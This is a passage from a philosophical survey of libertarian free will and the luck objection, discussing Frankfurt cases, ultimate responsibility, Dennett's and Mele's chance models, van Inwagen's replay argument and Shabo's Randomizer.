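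Widerker objects that a, b and c determine the choice, because they cause the rest of the sequence. Stump replies that raising a hand also ends a chain of nerve signals and muscle contractions, and libertarians do not call it unfree for that reason, provided the chain had an undetermined beginning. Widerker also objects that Jones had the power to prevent a, b and c from firing. Stump answers that this would take a mental act before any of the firing, and so a mind that can act apart from the brain, which libertarians need not believe in. But if, as this answer suggests, Jones does nothing to make a, b and c fire, then he did not bring about the only undetermined event in the story, and it is not obvious why the choice that follows should have its source in him.

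*Source libertarians* such as Stump and Linda Zagzebski must also explain what is wrong with determinism if it isn't the loss of alternatives. Their answer, as Shabo summarises it in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, is that people are not the ultimate source of anything that deterministic causes make them do. Someone can be the ultimate source of an action even when circumstances leave no alternative, so long as those circumstances do not produce the action. Black's readiness to intervene does not produce the action, but under determinism the past and the laws of nature would. In *Why Frankfurt-style cases don't help (much)*, Levy accepts that responsible people may lack alternatives, but argues that they still need certain powers that determinism arguably excludes.

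Van Inwagen's Direct Argument (1980) defends incompatibilism without mentioning alternatives. Nobody is responsible for the remote past or the laws of nature. If someone is not responsible for one thing, and a second is its inevitable consequence, she is not responsible for the second either. Under determinism, everything we do is an inevitable consequence of the remote past and the laws, so nobody is responsible for anything. But anyone who accepts Frankfurt's verdict on Jones has reason to doubt the rule about consequences. Jones is not responsible for Black's plans and powers, which make his decision inevitable, but according to Frankfurt he is responsible for the decision. Source libertarians can restrict the rule to cases where the first thing actually brings about the second. The restricted rule fits the case of Jones, but a compatibilist will ask for a reason to believe it.

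Shabo objects that source libertarians do not escape the problem of chance. They still believe that people often choose between two open options and that the outcome is sometimes up to the person choosing. If they cannot explain how it can be, they cannot explain responsibility in the cases they regard as central. He adds that an argument like van Inwagen's might show that undetermined actions also lack whatever source libertarians require in place of alternatives. The case of Grey and his device makes this a serious worry.

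### Ultimate responsibility and its regress

Some people seem responsible for acts they could not have avoided, even when no one like Black is waiting to intervene. Martin Luther is supposed to have said, when he refused to recant, that he could do no other, and people still praise him for refusing. Van Inwagen describes an ambulance driver who goes to the wrong address because methamphetamine has ruined his memory, and whose patient dies. By then he could not have remembered the right address, but he took the drug voluntarily and knew its effects. The usual explanation, which van Inwagen gives for the politician who can no longer refuse a bribe, is that the responsibility goes back to earlier choices the person could have made differently.

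Kane builds this idea into his account of free will. Besides the ability to do otherwise, he requires *ultimate responsibility*, which means that the agent must be responsible to some degree for anything that was a sufficient condition, cause or motive of the action. If Luther's character was sufficient for his refusal, he must be partly responsible for his character, so something he did earlier must have helped to form it. If that earlier act also had a sufficient cause, he must be partly responsible for that cause too, and so on back through his life.

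Luther's life had a beginning, so the series cannot go back forever. If it ends in sufficient causes that existed before he was born, he was not responsible for them, and so was not ultimately responsible for anything. Otherwise it must end in an act of his that had no sufficient cause. Kane concludes that there must be such acts, which he calls self-forming actions. As he intends, this route to indeterminism avoids the unresolved dispute over what "able to do otherwise" means. But a compatibilist can reject the new condition, since we seldom ask, before praising or blaming people, whether they formed their own characters.

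Galen Strawson accepts a demand like Kane's and argues that nobody could meet it. In *Freedom and Belief* (1986) he defines a free agent as one who can be truly or ultimately responsible for her actions. He argues that when Alice acts for a reason, what she does depends on her character, her values and the way she weighs reasons. To be ultimately responsible for the act, she must be ultimately responsible for these, so she must have chosen them in the light of some earlier values. She must then be ultimately responsible for those earlier values, which requires a still earlier choice. To complete the series she would have had to create herself from nothing.

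This argument does not depend on determinism. If chance had altered Alice's values at some point, she would be no more responsible for the result than if her upbringing had altered them. Harrison (2005), in *Free Will and Luck*, makes a similar point about luck. People do not choose their heredity or upbringing, and indeterminism does not give them more control over either.

Kane's condition is weaker than Strawson's. Kane requires Alice to be responsible only for what was *sufficient* for her choice. If her character left it open whether she would lie, she need not have created her character to be ultimately responsible for telling the truth. Strawson can answer that her character then does not explain why she told the truth rather than lied, and that whatever made the difference was not her doing. They disagree about what happens at the undetermined choice itself, so neither can settle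 the matter by appealing to the past. Harrison gives up the demand for complete control. He says determinism destroys our ownership of what we do, and that ownership is compatible with some luck and even requires it.

### What the words "free will" mean

Van Inwagen thinks philosophers should never have included the source of our actions in the definition of free will. In the 1960s, he says, "free will" was a technical term that meant only the ability to do otherwise. Then Kane and others began to write that free will also seems to require that our actions originate in us. Van Inwagen compares this to saying that locomotion requires change of position and something else as well. He thinks the phrase has become "that useless thing, an ambiguous term of art", and he would rather not use it.

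Van Inwagen is right that redefining "free will" does not answer the original question. If Kane shows that determinism rules out ultimate responsibility, we still do not know whether it rules out the ability to choose otherwise. And if Frankfurt is right, Jones lacks free will in van Inwagen's sense, the ability to choose otherwise, and is responsible anyway. But this does not show that the source condition is unimportant. Kane could drop the words "free will" and ask whether an agent is to blame for an act whose sufficient causes all lay outside her, and van Inwagen would still have to answer that question.

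### Where the indeterminism must be

If Alice must have been able to lie, nothing may settle her choice before she makes it. Suppose chance affects only which memories come to mind while she is thinking, and her final state of mind then determines that she will tell the truth. Once she is in that state, she can no longer choose to lie. Chance that acts between her decision and her speaking comes too late, because it could only make her say something she had not chosen to say. The alternative must also be a real one. Shabo requires that if the agent had done the other thing, she would have done it voluntarily and intentionally, so the possibility of a sudden spasm is not enough. For someone like Luther, the open choice may have come years earlier, but it must meet the same standard.

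The source condition is less strict about timing. Mele's notion of *ultimate control*, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires that events wholly external to the agent were not sufficient for the decision at any time before it. A single break in determinism at the right place between Alice's birth and her choice could satisfy this, even if her state of mind then determined what she chose. Kane requires the break to occur in one of her own acts, and Stump places it at the start of the choice. In each case, the break is meant to prevent outside factors from settling what she does. Random noise in her brain could also do this without making the choice hers.

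## Why is a decision made by a coin or a random device not free?

The suspicion that an undetermined act would not belong to the person who performs it is much older than quantum physics. In *The same subject continu'd*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that we hold people responsible only for acts that come from something lasting in them. An act is over in a moment, and if it did not come from the agent's character or disposition, it can bring him neither honour nor disgrace. A man who committed a horrible crime in this way would be as innocent afterwards as on the day he was born. Hume thought our ordinary judgements support this. We blame people less for what they do in haste than for what they plan, because a hasty temper shows itself only now and then. We forgive those who repent and reform, because their crimes no longer show what they are like.

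Hume distinguished the liberty of *spontaneity*, which is freedom from force, from the liberty of *indifference*, which is the absence of necessity and causes. He thought spontaneity was the only kind worth keeping. In the *Treatise*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will* notes, he tends to use "liberty" to mean indifference, so he could write that liberty and chance are synonymous.

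In *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*, Hobart (1934), the pen name of Dickinson S. Miller, held that praise and blame describe a person's character. We reproach ourselves by saying "How thoughtless!" or "How selfish!", and when we call someone good because of a brave act, we imply that the act came from her goodness. Hobart thought libertarians contradict themselves when they call her good because of the act but deny that her goodness determined it. So far as an act of will is undetermined, he wrote, it is "born at the moment, of nothing". It might as well have come from a "freakish demon", or be like a man's legs springing up and carrying him where he did not want to go. J. J. C. Smart later said he would feel less free if a quantum trigger in his brain might make him leap into the garden and eat a slug (quoted by Information Philosopher in *Free Will as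 Involving Indeterminacy and Inconceivable Without It*).

Libertarians sometimes reply that the self stands apart from its motives and decides between them. Hobart compared these libertarians to villagers who listened to a pastor carefully explain how a steam engine works and then asked whether there wasn't a horse inside. The horse corresponds to the self behind the motives. Either this self decides as it prefers, in which case its preference determines the decision, or its decision comes from nothing.

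Hume and Hobart both assumed that an undetermined act would have no cause in the person. But if Anscombe was right that causes need not necessitate their effects, Alice's honesty could cause her to tell the truth without making it inevitable. Her act would then come from a lasting part of her character, and by Hume's own standard she could deserve credit for it. It would also be unlike a spasm or eating a slug, because she has a reason for it. Anton (2025), in *Must Indeterminate Rational Actions Be Random?*, imagines a woman who suddenly starts dancing the hokey pokey, to her own surprise, and points out that libertarians need not count such behaviour as free. They can say that the only options open to us are those we have some reason to take.

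Hobart could still reply that Alice's fear of the consequences would have explained a lie equally well, so nothing in her character explains why she took one option and not the other.

### Two meanings of "random"

The objection often takes the form of a short argument. Every event is either causally determined or random. Libertarians say that free acts are not determined, so free acts must be random, and nobody is responsible for what happens at random. David Wiggins noticed that "random" is ambiguous in this argument, and Dennett (1978) explains the ambiguity in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*. If "random" means only "not causally determined", then every event is trivially either determined or random, but nothing follows about responsibility. If it also means "pointless" or "arbitrary", we may well not be responsible for random acts, but then we need a reason to believe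 that every undetermined act is random.

Wiggins suggested how an act could be undetermined without being pointless. A person's actions over time could form a sequence that we understand through her reasons, even though nobody could have deduced it from earlier conditions. We would not have to imagine the will giving "little pushes aimed from outside the physical world".

People also use "random" to mean "without a pattern". Dennett points out that a computer's random number generator is a deterministic process whose output has no pattern. Anton adds that undetermined acts can have a pattern, and that a pattern need not reflect a reason. For example, a man's lottery numbers may happen to match his relatives' birthdays without his noticing. Anton concludes that libertarians need not answer the charge of randomness. If a critic who says that free acts happen by chance means only that nothing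 determines them, the libertarian can agree, because libertarians already hold that view.

This conclusion is premature, because an outcome can fit someone's reasons perfectly and still be outside her control. A gambler who bets on red has a good reason to want the ball to land on red, but she does not make it land there. So wherever chance might affect what Alice does, we need to ask both whether she has a reason for what happens and whether she controls which of the possible outcomes occurs.

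### Alice obeys a coin

Suppose Alice cannot make up her mind, so she decides to toss a coin and tell the truth if it lands heads or lie if it lands tails. Suppose also that nothing determines how this coin lands, since the fall of an ordinary coin may be determined even though nobody can predict it.

When Alice tosses a coin to decide whether to tell the truth or lie, only the way it lands has to be undetermined. She controls whether she tosses it, which answer goes with which side, and whether she follows the result, since she could ignore it. She does not control whether it lands heads. If it does and she tells the truth, she acts intentionally and for a reason, namely that she resolved to follow the coin. But her only reason for telling the truth rather than lying is that the coin landed heads.

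Tossing the coin does not remove her responsibility. If it lands tails and she lies, the person she deceives can blame her for leaving the matter to a coin and for acting on the result. If it lands heads and she tells the truth, she deserves little credit, because she was just as ready to lie. This fits Hume's view, since we learn something about her from her willingness to toss the coin, but not from how it lands.

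Leaving a decision to a coin is sometimes sensible. In *Decision Making*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, Alfred Mele says he tossed a coin to decide whether to discuss a further kind of luck, and then left that discussion out. He was free to toss the coin and free to ignore the result. But a libertarian who explains Mele's freedom this way must also explain why his decisions to toss the coin and to accept the result were free. She thinks those decisions had to be undetermined, but saying that Mele made them by tossing another coin would not help.

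### Buttons and pedals

Alice chose to let chance affect her, but chance can also affect people without their asking. Dennett describes an "answer box", a machine with Yes and No buttons, Yes and No pedals, and a small screen. Once a minute a device containing radium lights up either "use the buttons" or "use the pedals", and nothing determines which. An experimenter asks someone ten easy questions, such as whether Texas is bigger than Rhode Island, and offers a reward for following the instructions and a bonus for answering correctly.

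Suppose the person is a deterministic system and a physicist knows her exact state and all the laws. He still cannot predict whether she will move her finger or her foot, because that depends on the radium. He can only work out what she will do in response to each message. But anyone who knows that she wants the bonus can predict that she will say Texas is bigger.

Only her way of answering is undetermined. She controls her answers and has good reasons for them, and she has a good reason to use whichever buttons or pedals the screen indicates. She lacks control only over which instruction appears, which depends on the box. Dennett calls the example a cheap trick and does not expect libertarians to care about it.

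Hobart allowed that there might be slight undetermined swervings in what we do, but he claimed that any such absence of determination would be "no gain to freedom, but sheer loss of it". The answer box example suggests he was half right, because the radium does not make the person any freer but takes no freedom from her either. Her answers are as much her own as they would be if the box had only buttons.

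### Identical soup cans

Dennett next puts the random device inside the agent. A shopper wants a can of tomato soup and faces several hundred identical cans, all about equally near. Suppose that an undetermined event in her nervous system breaks the tie whenever she has no preference among her options. Her hand goes to one of the cans, and she does not get stuck like Buridan's ass, which in an old philosophical example stood hungry and thirsty midway between food and water and died because it had no reason to go to either one first.

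Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this *picking* and distinguished it from *choosing*. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that we choose when differences in our preferences settle what we take, and we pick when our preferences are symmetrical. Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, gives the example of being offered one sweet from a bowl of identical ones. You would rather have one than none, so you have a reason to take a sweet, but no reason to take any particular one. She adds that picking need not be trivial, because the reasons can balance even when the stakes are high.

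It is undetermined which can the shopper takes. She controls whether she buys soup and which kind, but she has no reason to take this can rather than its neighbour, and she does not control which one the tie-breaker selects. She minds neither of these things, so the case seems harmless, but it also seems useless to libertarians. As Dennett asks, what good is it to be free to choose this can of soup if one is not free to choose between buying it and stealing it?

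Picking does not even require indeterminism. According to Peter Stone's *The Concept of Picking*, a person who picks falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons, which could be as simple as a habit of reaching to the right. Stone distinguishes this from tossing a coin, which is a formal lottery. The shopper sets up no lottery, and she could not tell from her experience whether chance or habit had moved her hand.

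Dennett thinks undetermined tie-breaking may affect almost everything we do, since we rarely care about the exact timing and style of our movements. In the summer of 1974, many people confidently predicted that President Nixon would resign, without knowing whether he would mumble or tremble as he did so. Chance could have settled how he spoke without making the resignation any less intelligible. But a libertarian would not be reassured if his decision to murder his neighbour was determined and only the path of the blow was undetermined.

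Alice's choice differs from the shopper's because she cares a great deal which option she takes. In *Libertarianism*, Balaguer (2023) separates decisions like the shopper's from *torn decisions*, in which someone has reasons for several options, feels torn between them, and decides without resolving the conflict. In Anton's example, Gwen can switch off her uncle's life support now, so that his money will ransom her kidnapped daughter, or keep him alive until his heart can save her son. Whichever she does, she will have a reason for it, though a different one in each case.

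Such decisions are not clearly cases of either picking or choosing. Gwen is not indifferent, so she isn't picking. But if her decision is undetermined, differences in her preferences do not settle it, so on a strict reading of the definition she isn't choosing either. *The Act of Choice* offers a compatibilist account of this middle ground, on which our earlier beliefs and desires do not determine what we choose, but choosing differs from random picking because we often exercise abilities when we choose. A libertarian also needs the past and the laws to leave the choice open, and these may settle it even when beliefs and desires do not, as in List's toy model. If the past and the laws do leave it open, an inner tie-breaker is no longer harmless, because it could settle whether Gwen saves her daughter or her son.

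### A roulette wheel in the head

Mele's model of what that might involve is a tiny roulette wheel in a person's head, with a thousand slots. When someone out walking comes to a fork in the path, two hundred slots might stand for deciding on the left fork, two hundred for deciding on the right, five hundred for continuing to think, and the last hundred for such things as turning back or sitting down. Her beliefs, desires, habits and reasoning fix how many slots each outcome gets. A ball drops onto the wheel, and where it lands is a matter of chance. Unless one outcome has more than half the slots, neighbouring slots always stand for different outcomes, so if the ball had landed one slot over, the outcome would have been different.

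Here the decision itself is undetermined. The walker has reasons, since each outcome has its slots because of something she thinks or wants. She can also affect the odds. Mele's example is that someone who gave up smoking a year ago probably has fewer slots for lighting a cigarette than he used to. But she does not control which slot the ball lands in.

How much this matters depends on the options. If the walker has no reason to prefer either path, an even chance of each should be fine with her. But Mele imagines a president who thinks it would be best not to order a nuclear attack and who still has several slots for pressing the button. Dennett says it would be "insane" to hope for a coin flip after we have deliberated and decided what is best. In his own model, chance affects only which considerations come to mind beforehand.

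Mele compares a sensible person to a blackjack player who learns to count cards to depend less on luck. The sensible person will try to become so good at resisting temptation that she has no chance of deciding against her better judgement. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that an open alternative makes a choice free, because we seem to lose that freedom as we get better at resisting temptation. A libertarian can answer, as Kane does about Luther, that the person's own earlier choices closed the alternative, not the remote past.

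This answer depends on her having controlled the earlier choices. In Mele's story, Joe's college has expelled him and his parents have disowned him. He decides to buy a gun, later decides not to sell it, and then decides to use it to frighten a shopkeeper into handing over money. When the shopkeeper reaches under the counter, Joe decides to fire a warning shot and accidentally hits him in the hand. Each time, the ball on Joe's roulette wheel could have landed one slot away, and he would have made a better decision. Mele suggests that Joe may still have significant responsibility, because his actions shaped the wheel over many years. But if his earlier decisions also came from a wheel, he shaped it partly by luck, and we need a reason to think he controlled any of the spins.

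Mele is impatient with people who want a kind of control that leaves a decision open but nothing to chance, which he calls "Magic". If Joe's decision to buy the gun was open, there was a chance until he made it that he would not make it then, so openness without chance is impossible. Mele is right about that, but a critic can accept that either decision had some chance of occurring and still ask how the landing of the ball is related to Joe's deciding. If the ball lands first and makes him decide, his decision happens to him, much as Hobart's man finds his legs carrying him away. If the landing of the ball only represents Joe's deciding, there is no device in his head, and the model gives the odds of each decision without showing who or what settles it. Shabo takes the comparison further with an imaginary device he calls the Randomizer.

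### Martians and idle chance

Balaguer imagines Martians who control all of a person's decisions by remote control. Undetermined events occur between their manipulations and her decisions, so it is undetermined whether each manipulation succeeds. This indeterminism weakens the Martians' control over her, but she still controls nothing, and her decisions do not come from her own reasons.

If the undetermined events occur inside an agent's brain, her decisions even meet Mele's requirement of ultimate control. So libertarians who rely on indeterminism must also say what the agent contributes to the decision.

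Balaguer's other example has the opposite fault. A woman's own desires cause her decisions, and the objective chance that she will decide as she does is never lower than 0.9999999. Her decisions are undetermined, and they are her own, at least in the compatibilist sense. But the chance of her deciding differently, at most one in ten million, almost never has any effect. If her decisions are her own, this is despite the indeterminism. Balaguer concludes that a libertarian must show that indeterminism helps make a decision the agent's own, and that it is not enough to show that a decision can be both undetermined and the agent's own. The indeterminism does not help in this way in any of the cases with coins, radium or soup cans.

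A libertarian who relies on the Consequence Argument might say that indeterminism only has to remove an obstacle, since a determined choice could not be up to the agent. Balaguer's definition allows this, because indeterminism can be simply a necessary condition of the agent's control. But removing an obstacle helps only if there is some control that the obstacle was blocking. The person with the tiny chance of deciding differently can already choose otherwise in the libertarian's sense, since both decisions are consistent with the past and the laws of nature, but it is hard to believe that her freedom consisted in that one chance in ten million.

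### Randomness that looks like freedom

People may nevertheless take randomness for a sign of freedom. The psychologists Jeffrey Ebert and Daniel Wegner tested this in *Mistaking randomness for free will* (2011). In one experiment, participants prompted to perform a random sequence of actions experienced their actions as more freely chosen than did participants prompted to perform a deterministic sequence. In another, participants watched animated figures and judged a figure's behaviour to be more freely chosen if its actions formed a random sequence, even when the randomness came largely from the figure's surroundings.

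The experiment with the figures resembles Dennett's answer box. An observer might think a person who switched irregularly between buttons and pedals was freer than one who always pressed buttons, although the variety came entirely from the radium. If our own unpredictable behaviour can make us feel free, then the feeling of freedom is weak evidence that we control what we do. Hume similarly remarked that when we do something capricious to refute someone who denies that we are free, we are acting from a motive, the desire to show our liberty.

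The experiments do not show whether freedom requires indeterminism. A deterministic computer program can produce a sequence without a pattern, so the participants could have had the same impressions in a deterministic world. Their impressions also cannot show whether those who performed the random sequence were less free than they felt. We can call their impression a mistake only if we already think that a free act differs from a random one. The cases of the coin and the wheel give some reason to think so, but a libertarian still has to say what the difference is when the choice is undetermined.

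## Does an undetermined choice differ from a coin toss?

Van Inwagen doubts that an undetermined choice differs from a coin toss. His *replay argument*, also called the rollback argument, is meant to establish the same conclusion as the Mind argument without using rule Beta. Alice has just told the truth, and nothing settled beforehand that she would. Suppose God returns the universe to its exact state a minute earlier and lets events unfold again. Alice has the same character and reasons, and no memory of the first time. She might tell the truth again, or she might lie.

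Now suppose that God does this a thousand times. Van Inwagen expects the proportion of truths to settle down. In a passage that Peped quotes, he mentions that Alice might lie in thirty per cent of the replays, but he works with the simplest case, in which truths and lies come out about equal. After a hundred replays she has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times. After a thousand she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. (The totals of 101 and 1,001 make sense if he is counting the original occasion.) He thinks that as we watch, we will become convinced that the outcome of the next replay is a matter of chance. Since the original occasion was no different from the replays, he concludes that it was a matter of chance too. In that case, he cannot see how Alice was both able to tell the truth and able to lie.

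### What the frequency shows

If the chance of telling the truth is one half on every run, we should expect 500.5 truths in 1,001 runs. The standard deviation, or how far such a count typically falls from the expected number, is √(1,001 × 0.5 × 0.5), about 16. Van Inwagen's 493 is only 7.5 below the expected number, so a fair coin could easily have produced the same record.

If Alice has a 0.9 chance of telling the truth, we should expect about 901 truths in 1,001 runs, with a standard deviation of √(1,001 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5. The count would fall between 882 and 920 about 95% of the time. A total of 493 would be more than forty standard deviations too low, so we could easily tell this Alice from the first one. Her honesty evidently affects what she does. But a coin with the right bias would give the same record, and in the hundred or so runs in which she lies, she is exactly as honest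 beforehand as in the others.

A stable frequency therefore shows how strongly Alice's situation favours each choice, but not who or what settles a particular run. The replays illustrate what it means for a choice to be undetermined, but they add no evidence, since anyone who knew that the chance was 0.9 could have predicted the frequency without watching them. The argument depends on a further claim, that nobody controls a choice that had some chance of not occurring.

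### Two meanings of "chance"

Laura Ekstrom rejects this claim. According to Shabo, she finds much the same ambiguity in "chance" that Wiggins found in "random". If a matter of chance is anything whose prior probability was less than 1, all undetermined acts qualify, but this leaves open whether they are unfree. If it is something that happens unpredictably and without intention or purpose, it is arguably not a free act, but undetermined acts need not be matters of chance in this sense.

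Van Inwagen argues that a probability below 1 is enough to take away ability. Suppose you are running for office and I, your best friend, know something discreditable about you. You beg me not to tell the press. God has informed me that there is a 0.57 chance that I will keep silent and a 0.43 chance that I will tell, so if there were a million exact duplicates of me in this situation, about 430,000 would tell. Van Inwagen thinks I could not in good conscience promise to keep silent. He also thinks that if I believed I was able to keep silent, I would think myself in a position to promise it. He concludes that I should not regard myself as able to keep silent.

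Michael Bratman objected that making the promise might itself settle that I will keep it. Van Inwagen then added that what I will do remains undetermined even if I promise. Widerker and Schnall (2015), in *On the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, answer that people who make promises always still have the power to break them when the time comes, and nobody thinks this makes promising improper. Also, if the chance of my keeping silent were 0.999, I could properly promise to do so, although my silence would be just as undetermined. A promise can be improper because of what I expect to do, rather than because I am unable to keep it, as in van Inwagen's puzzle about promising to say "No".

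Widerker and Schnall also question what we would think as we watched the replays. They say we would believe that Alice controlled what she did in each one, because we normally believe this of people who act deliberately. Even if we could not predict what she would do or explain why it varied, it would not follow that she was a passive victim of chance. They may be right about what many observers would think, but van Inwagen's observers could ask what makes this belief true.

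Ekstrom's distinction and the reply about promising show that indeterminism does not by itself rule out control, but neither explains how Alice controls which choice she makes.

### Putting the indeterminism into deliberation

In *Indeterminist Free Will*, McCall and Lowe (2005) say van Inwagen puts the indeterminism in the wrong place. In his story everything depends on one undetermined event, Alice's choice. They prefer Kane's example of a woman deciding where to spend her holiday. She is about to choose Hawaii for the surfing when a photograph of the Grand Canyon draws her towards Colorado. Then she finds that renting a beach house would cost less than two weeks of trail-riding, and she chooses Hawaii after all. Both options remain physically possible until she decides.

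On McCall and Lowe's view, reasons do not come with fixed weights. The woman uses her judgement to decide how much each one matters, much as a judge does when writing an opinion, and she might weight them slightly differently if the same deliberation were replayed. In a thousand replays, she might choose Hawaii 452 times and Colorado 548 times. Each time she could justify every step she took, and McCall and Lowe hold that what happens for a reason does not happen by chance.

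They do not think it would help to add separate chance events to Alice's deliberation, such as one that made her think of a good reason to lie. If she followed that reason, her choice would still be due to chance. If her choice did not depend on it, it would be random whether she had a reason for what she did. They distinguish such events from an indeterministic process. The probability of heads jumps to 1 or 0 when a coin lands, whereas the probability that the woman chooses Hawaii rises and falls smoothly until she decides.

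The smooth change in probability cannot give her control. Imagine an idealised speck of dust that air molecules jostle back and forth in a narrow channel with an exit at each end. The probability that it will leave by the right-hand exit also changes without jumps as it moves, and reaches 1 or 0 only when it gets out, yet nobody controls the speck. McCall and Lowe must therefore rely on the woman's judgement, and they say that control consists in weighing and weighting reasons. But God could start the replays just before she decides how much a beach house matters to her. She would give it more weight in some replays than in others, and nothing beforehand would explain the difference.

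Babakhanian (2024), in *Thomist Libertarianism is Committed to Mysterianism*, finds a similar difficulty in two libertarian readings of Thomas Aquinas. One places the indeterminism in the intellect's judgement about what to do, and the other in the will's assent to one of the intellect's judgements. Defenders of both admit that they cannot fully explain what finally moves the agent one way, and Babakhanian concludes that neither account would reassure someone watching Alice's replays. He thinks the defenders must accept, with van Inwagen, that free will is a mystery, but not that this refutes their accounts.

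### Do free choices have chances?

Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, objects to an earlier step in the replay argument. Van Inwagen expects the proportion of replays in which Alice tells the truth to settle down because of the law of large numbers. By this law, if an outcome has the same probability in each of many independent trials, its frequency will very probably be close to that probability. But the law applies only to outcomes that have a probability, so van Inwagen cannot use it to show that Alice's choice has a definite chance without assuming that it does.

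Without that assumption, the proportion of lies might never settle as the replays continue. In Buchak's example, Alice lies the first time, tells the truth the next 9 times, lies the next 90, tells the truth the next 900, and so on. She has lied 91 times after 100 runs and still only 91 times after 1,000, and the proportion keeps swinging between about one in eleven and about ten in eleven. Nothing in the description of the replays makes this sequence unlikely, and we can never run the experiment.

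Buchak concludes that libertarians who think a free act cannot have a definite chance beforehand can respond by denying that free acts have such chances. She argues that physics may allow this. Quantum mechanics gives the probabilities of a measurement's possible results if someone makes it, but the philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that it gives no probability that anyone will make the measurement. Buchak admits that this response is harder to accept for those who believe that our decisions are just tiny physical events of the kind quantum mechanics describes.

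Denying that Alice's choice has a definite chance also creates a problem for libertarians. We could no longer say that her honesty gave her a nine in ten chance of telling the truth, so we would need some other account of what her honesty contributes. The comparison with a coin would no longer apply, but the question about control would remain. Alice would still tell the truth in some replays and lie in others, with no difference beforehand, and we still wouldn't know what settles her choice.

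### Could any pattern show control?

In *The replay argument against agential control*, Pruss (2022) asks which results would be evidence that Alice controls her choice if we could watch the replays. The proportion of replays in which she tells the truth might settle at some number between 0 and 1, she might do the same thing every time, or the proportion might never settle. Van Inwagen thinks the first result would count against control. Pruss says libertarians should think the second would too, because it suggests that something compels her. But a hypothesis cannot lose support from every possible result, so if both of these would count against control, the third would have to count in its favour.

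Pruss argues that Alice would not have more control if the proportion kept swinging instead of settling. A swinging proportion looks, if anything, more random. If the swings formed a neat pattern, as in Buchak's example, the pattern would be a fluke, since Alice remembers nothing from one replay to the next and so cannot be producing it on purpose. Pruss concludes that a settled proportion is either neutral or slightly favourable to control.

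This depends on the claim that doing the same thing every time counts against control. A reader of Pruss's post objected that a man might save his wife from death in every replay and still do so freely. Pruss answered that a man with a good enough reason not to save her will sometimes act on it, and that a man without such a reason is not really choosing between two options. Compatibilists will side with the reader. Hobart would have said that saving her every time was the best possible sign that the rescue came from the man's character. If so, a settled proportion of one half could be evidence against control after all. Widerker and Schnall also think that Alice might tell the truth in every replay even though she was able to lie.

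Pruss's point is a good one against van Inwagen, who is a libertarian, but it does not show that Alice has control. If no record of her choices could reveal that control, we have to look at how each choice comes about.

### Clara and the Randomizer

Shabo's *Assimilation Argument* avoids the words "chance" and "luck". He challenges libertarians to say how an undetermined choice differs from an outcome that a random device has plainly produced. He is asking about what he calls a dual power, a power over *which* of two possible acts one performs. His random device, the Randomizer, is a quantum version of van Inwagen's device with two lights, one red and one white, which are equally likely to come on. Clara can turn its key to accept a bet, which doubles her stake if the light is red and loses it if the light is white. It is up to her whether a light comes on, but not which one.

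Clara does not know that the scientists who built the machine hid a second device in her head a month ago, while she was having a root canal. When they press a button as she is about to decide, this Mini-randomizer scrambles the signals in the parts of her brain that she deliberates with. It then gives them a jolt that makes turning the key and not turning it equally probable. The device works only half the time. When it fails, Clara decides through her own undetermined deliberation, and it so happens that the chance of her turning the key is also one half. There are four possible outcomes, each with a probability of one quarter:

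- O1: The device fails, and Clara turns the key.
- O2: The device fails, and Clara does not turn the key.
- O3: The device works, and Clara turns the key.
- O4: The device works, and Clara does not turn the key.

Shabo imagines replaying the scene from just before the scientists press the button. In 1,632 replays we would expect about 408 of each outcome. Just before Clara decides, her brain is in an equivalent state in all of them, and her decision to turn the key makes as much sense to her in O3 as in O1. Suppose that she turned the key and the red light came on. The argument then goes as follows:

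1. If it was not up to Clara that the light was red, then it was not up to her in O3 that she chose to turn the key.
2. It was not up to Clara that the light was red.
3. So it was not up to her in O3 that she chose to turn the key.
4. If her choice was not up to her in O3, it was not up to her in O1.
5. So it was not up to her in O1 that she chose to turn the key.

O1 is an ordinary undetermined choice, and the argument does not depend on anything particular to Clara or on the odds being even. If the argument succeeds, no undetermined choice is up to the person who makes it.

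Shabo thinks libertarians should target step 4, and they might do so by pointing to differences between O1 and O3. In O1 Clara makes up her own mind, and her choice rests on her reasons in a way that it does not in O3. Christopher Franklin, who defends an event-causal account, denies that what happens in O3 is an action at all, because the device has disrupted the normal connection between her reasons and her choice. He compares the argument to stories used against compatibilism, in which a manipulator makes someone choose a certain way. Compatibilists can answer that someone whose mind is under such control is no longer a genuine agent, and Franklin thinks libertarians can answer Shabo in the same way.

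Shabo replies that these differences are not enough. Even if Clara acts in O1, it does not follow that she has power over which act she performs. Incompatibilists should agree, because they think that people in a deterministic world would act but lack this power. Nor does it follow, if Clara acts on one of two competing sets of reasons, that it was up to her which set prevailed. To deny step 4, a libertarian must find something present in O1 but missing in O3 and show that it gives Clara this power. Franklin names something missing in O3 but does not yet explain how having it makes the outcome up to Clara.

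Step 1 is also more open to objection than Shabo allows. He thinks that denying it means denying that a device could randomise what happens in someone's brain. But as he describes it, the Mini-randomizer finishes just before Clara decides. It puts her into a state in which both choices are equally probable, and does not pick one. A phone call from a persuasive friend might also have left her evenly divided, and we would not conclude that her decision was not up to her. Shabo acknowledges in a note that some libertarians may say that a device that copied Clara's normal state exactly would also copy her power to choose. He replies that they need to say why. This seems fair, because they cannot tell whether the device has copied the power unless they can say what it is.

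### Bob and the bribe

The *luck argument* compares two possible worlds. Widerker and Schnall quote a recent example of Mele's about Bob (not the car thief of Mele's earlier story), who has to toss a coin at exactly noon to start a football game. Carl, a gambler who has bet that the toss will be late, offers him a bribe. Although tempted, Bob wants to do the right thing and tries as hard as he can to decide to toss the coin on time. But at noon he decides to cheat, pretends to look for the coin, and tosses it at 12:02. If his decision was free in the libertarian sense, then in another possible world with the same laws and the same past up to noon, Bob decides at noon to toss the coin at once.

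An earlier version of Mele's argument, applied to Bob, has these steps:

1. Suppose that Bob freely decides at noon to cheat.
2. If a decision is free, the person could have freely done something else at that moment.
3. So there is a possible world with the same laws and the same past up to noon in which Bob freely does something else, such as toss the coin.
4. Nothing that happened before noon explains the difference between the two worlds.
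5. If nothing beforehand explains the difference, it is just a matter of luck.
6. Nobody controls what is just a matter of luck, so Bob does not act freely in the other world.

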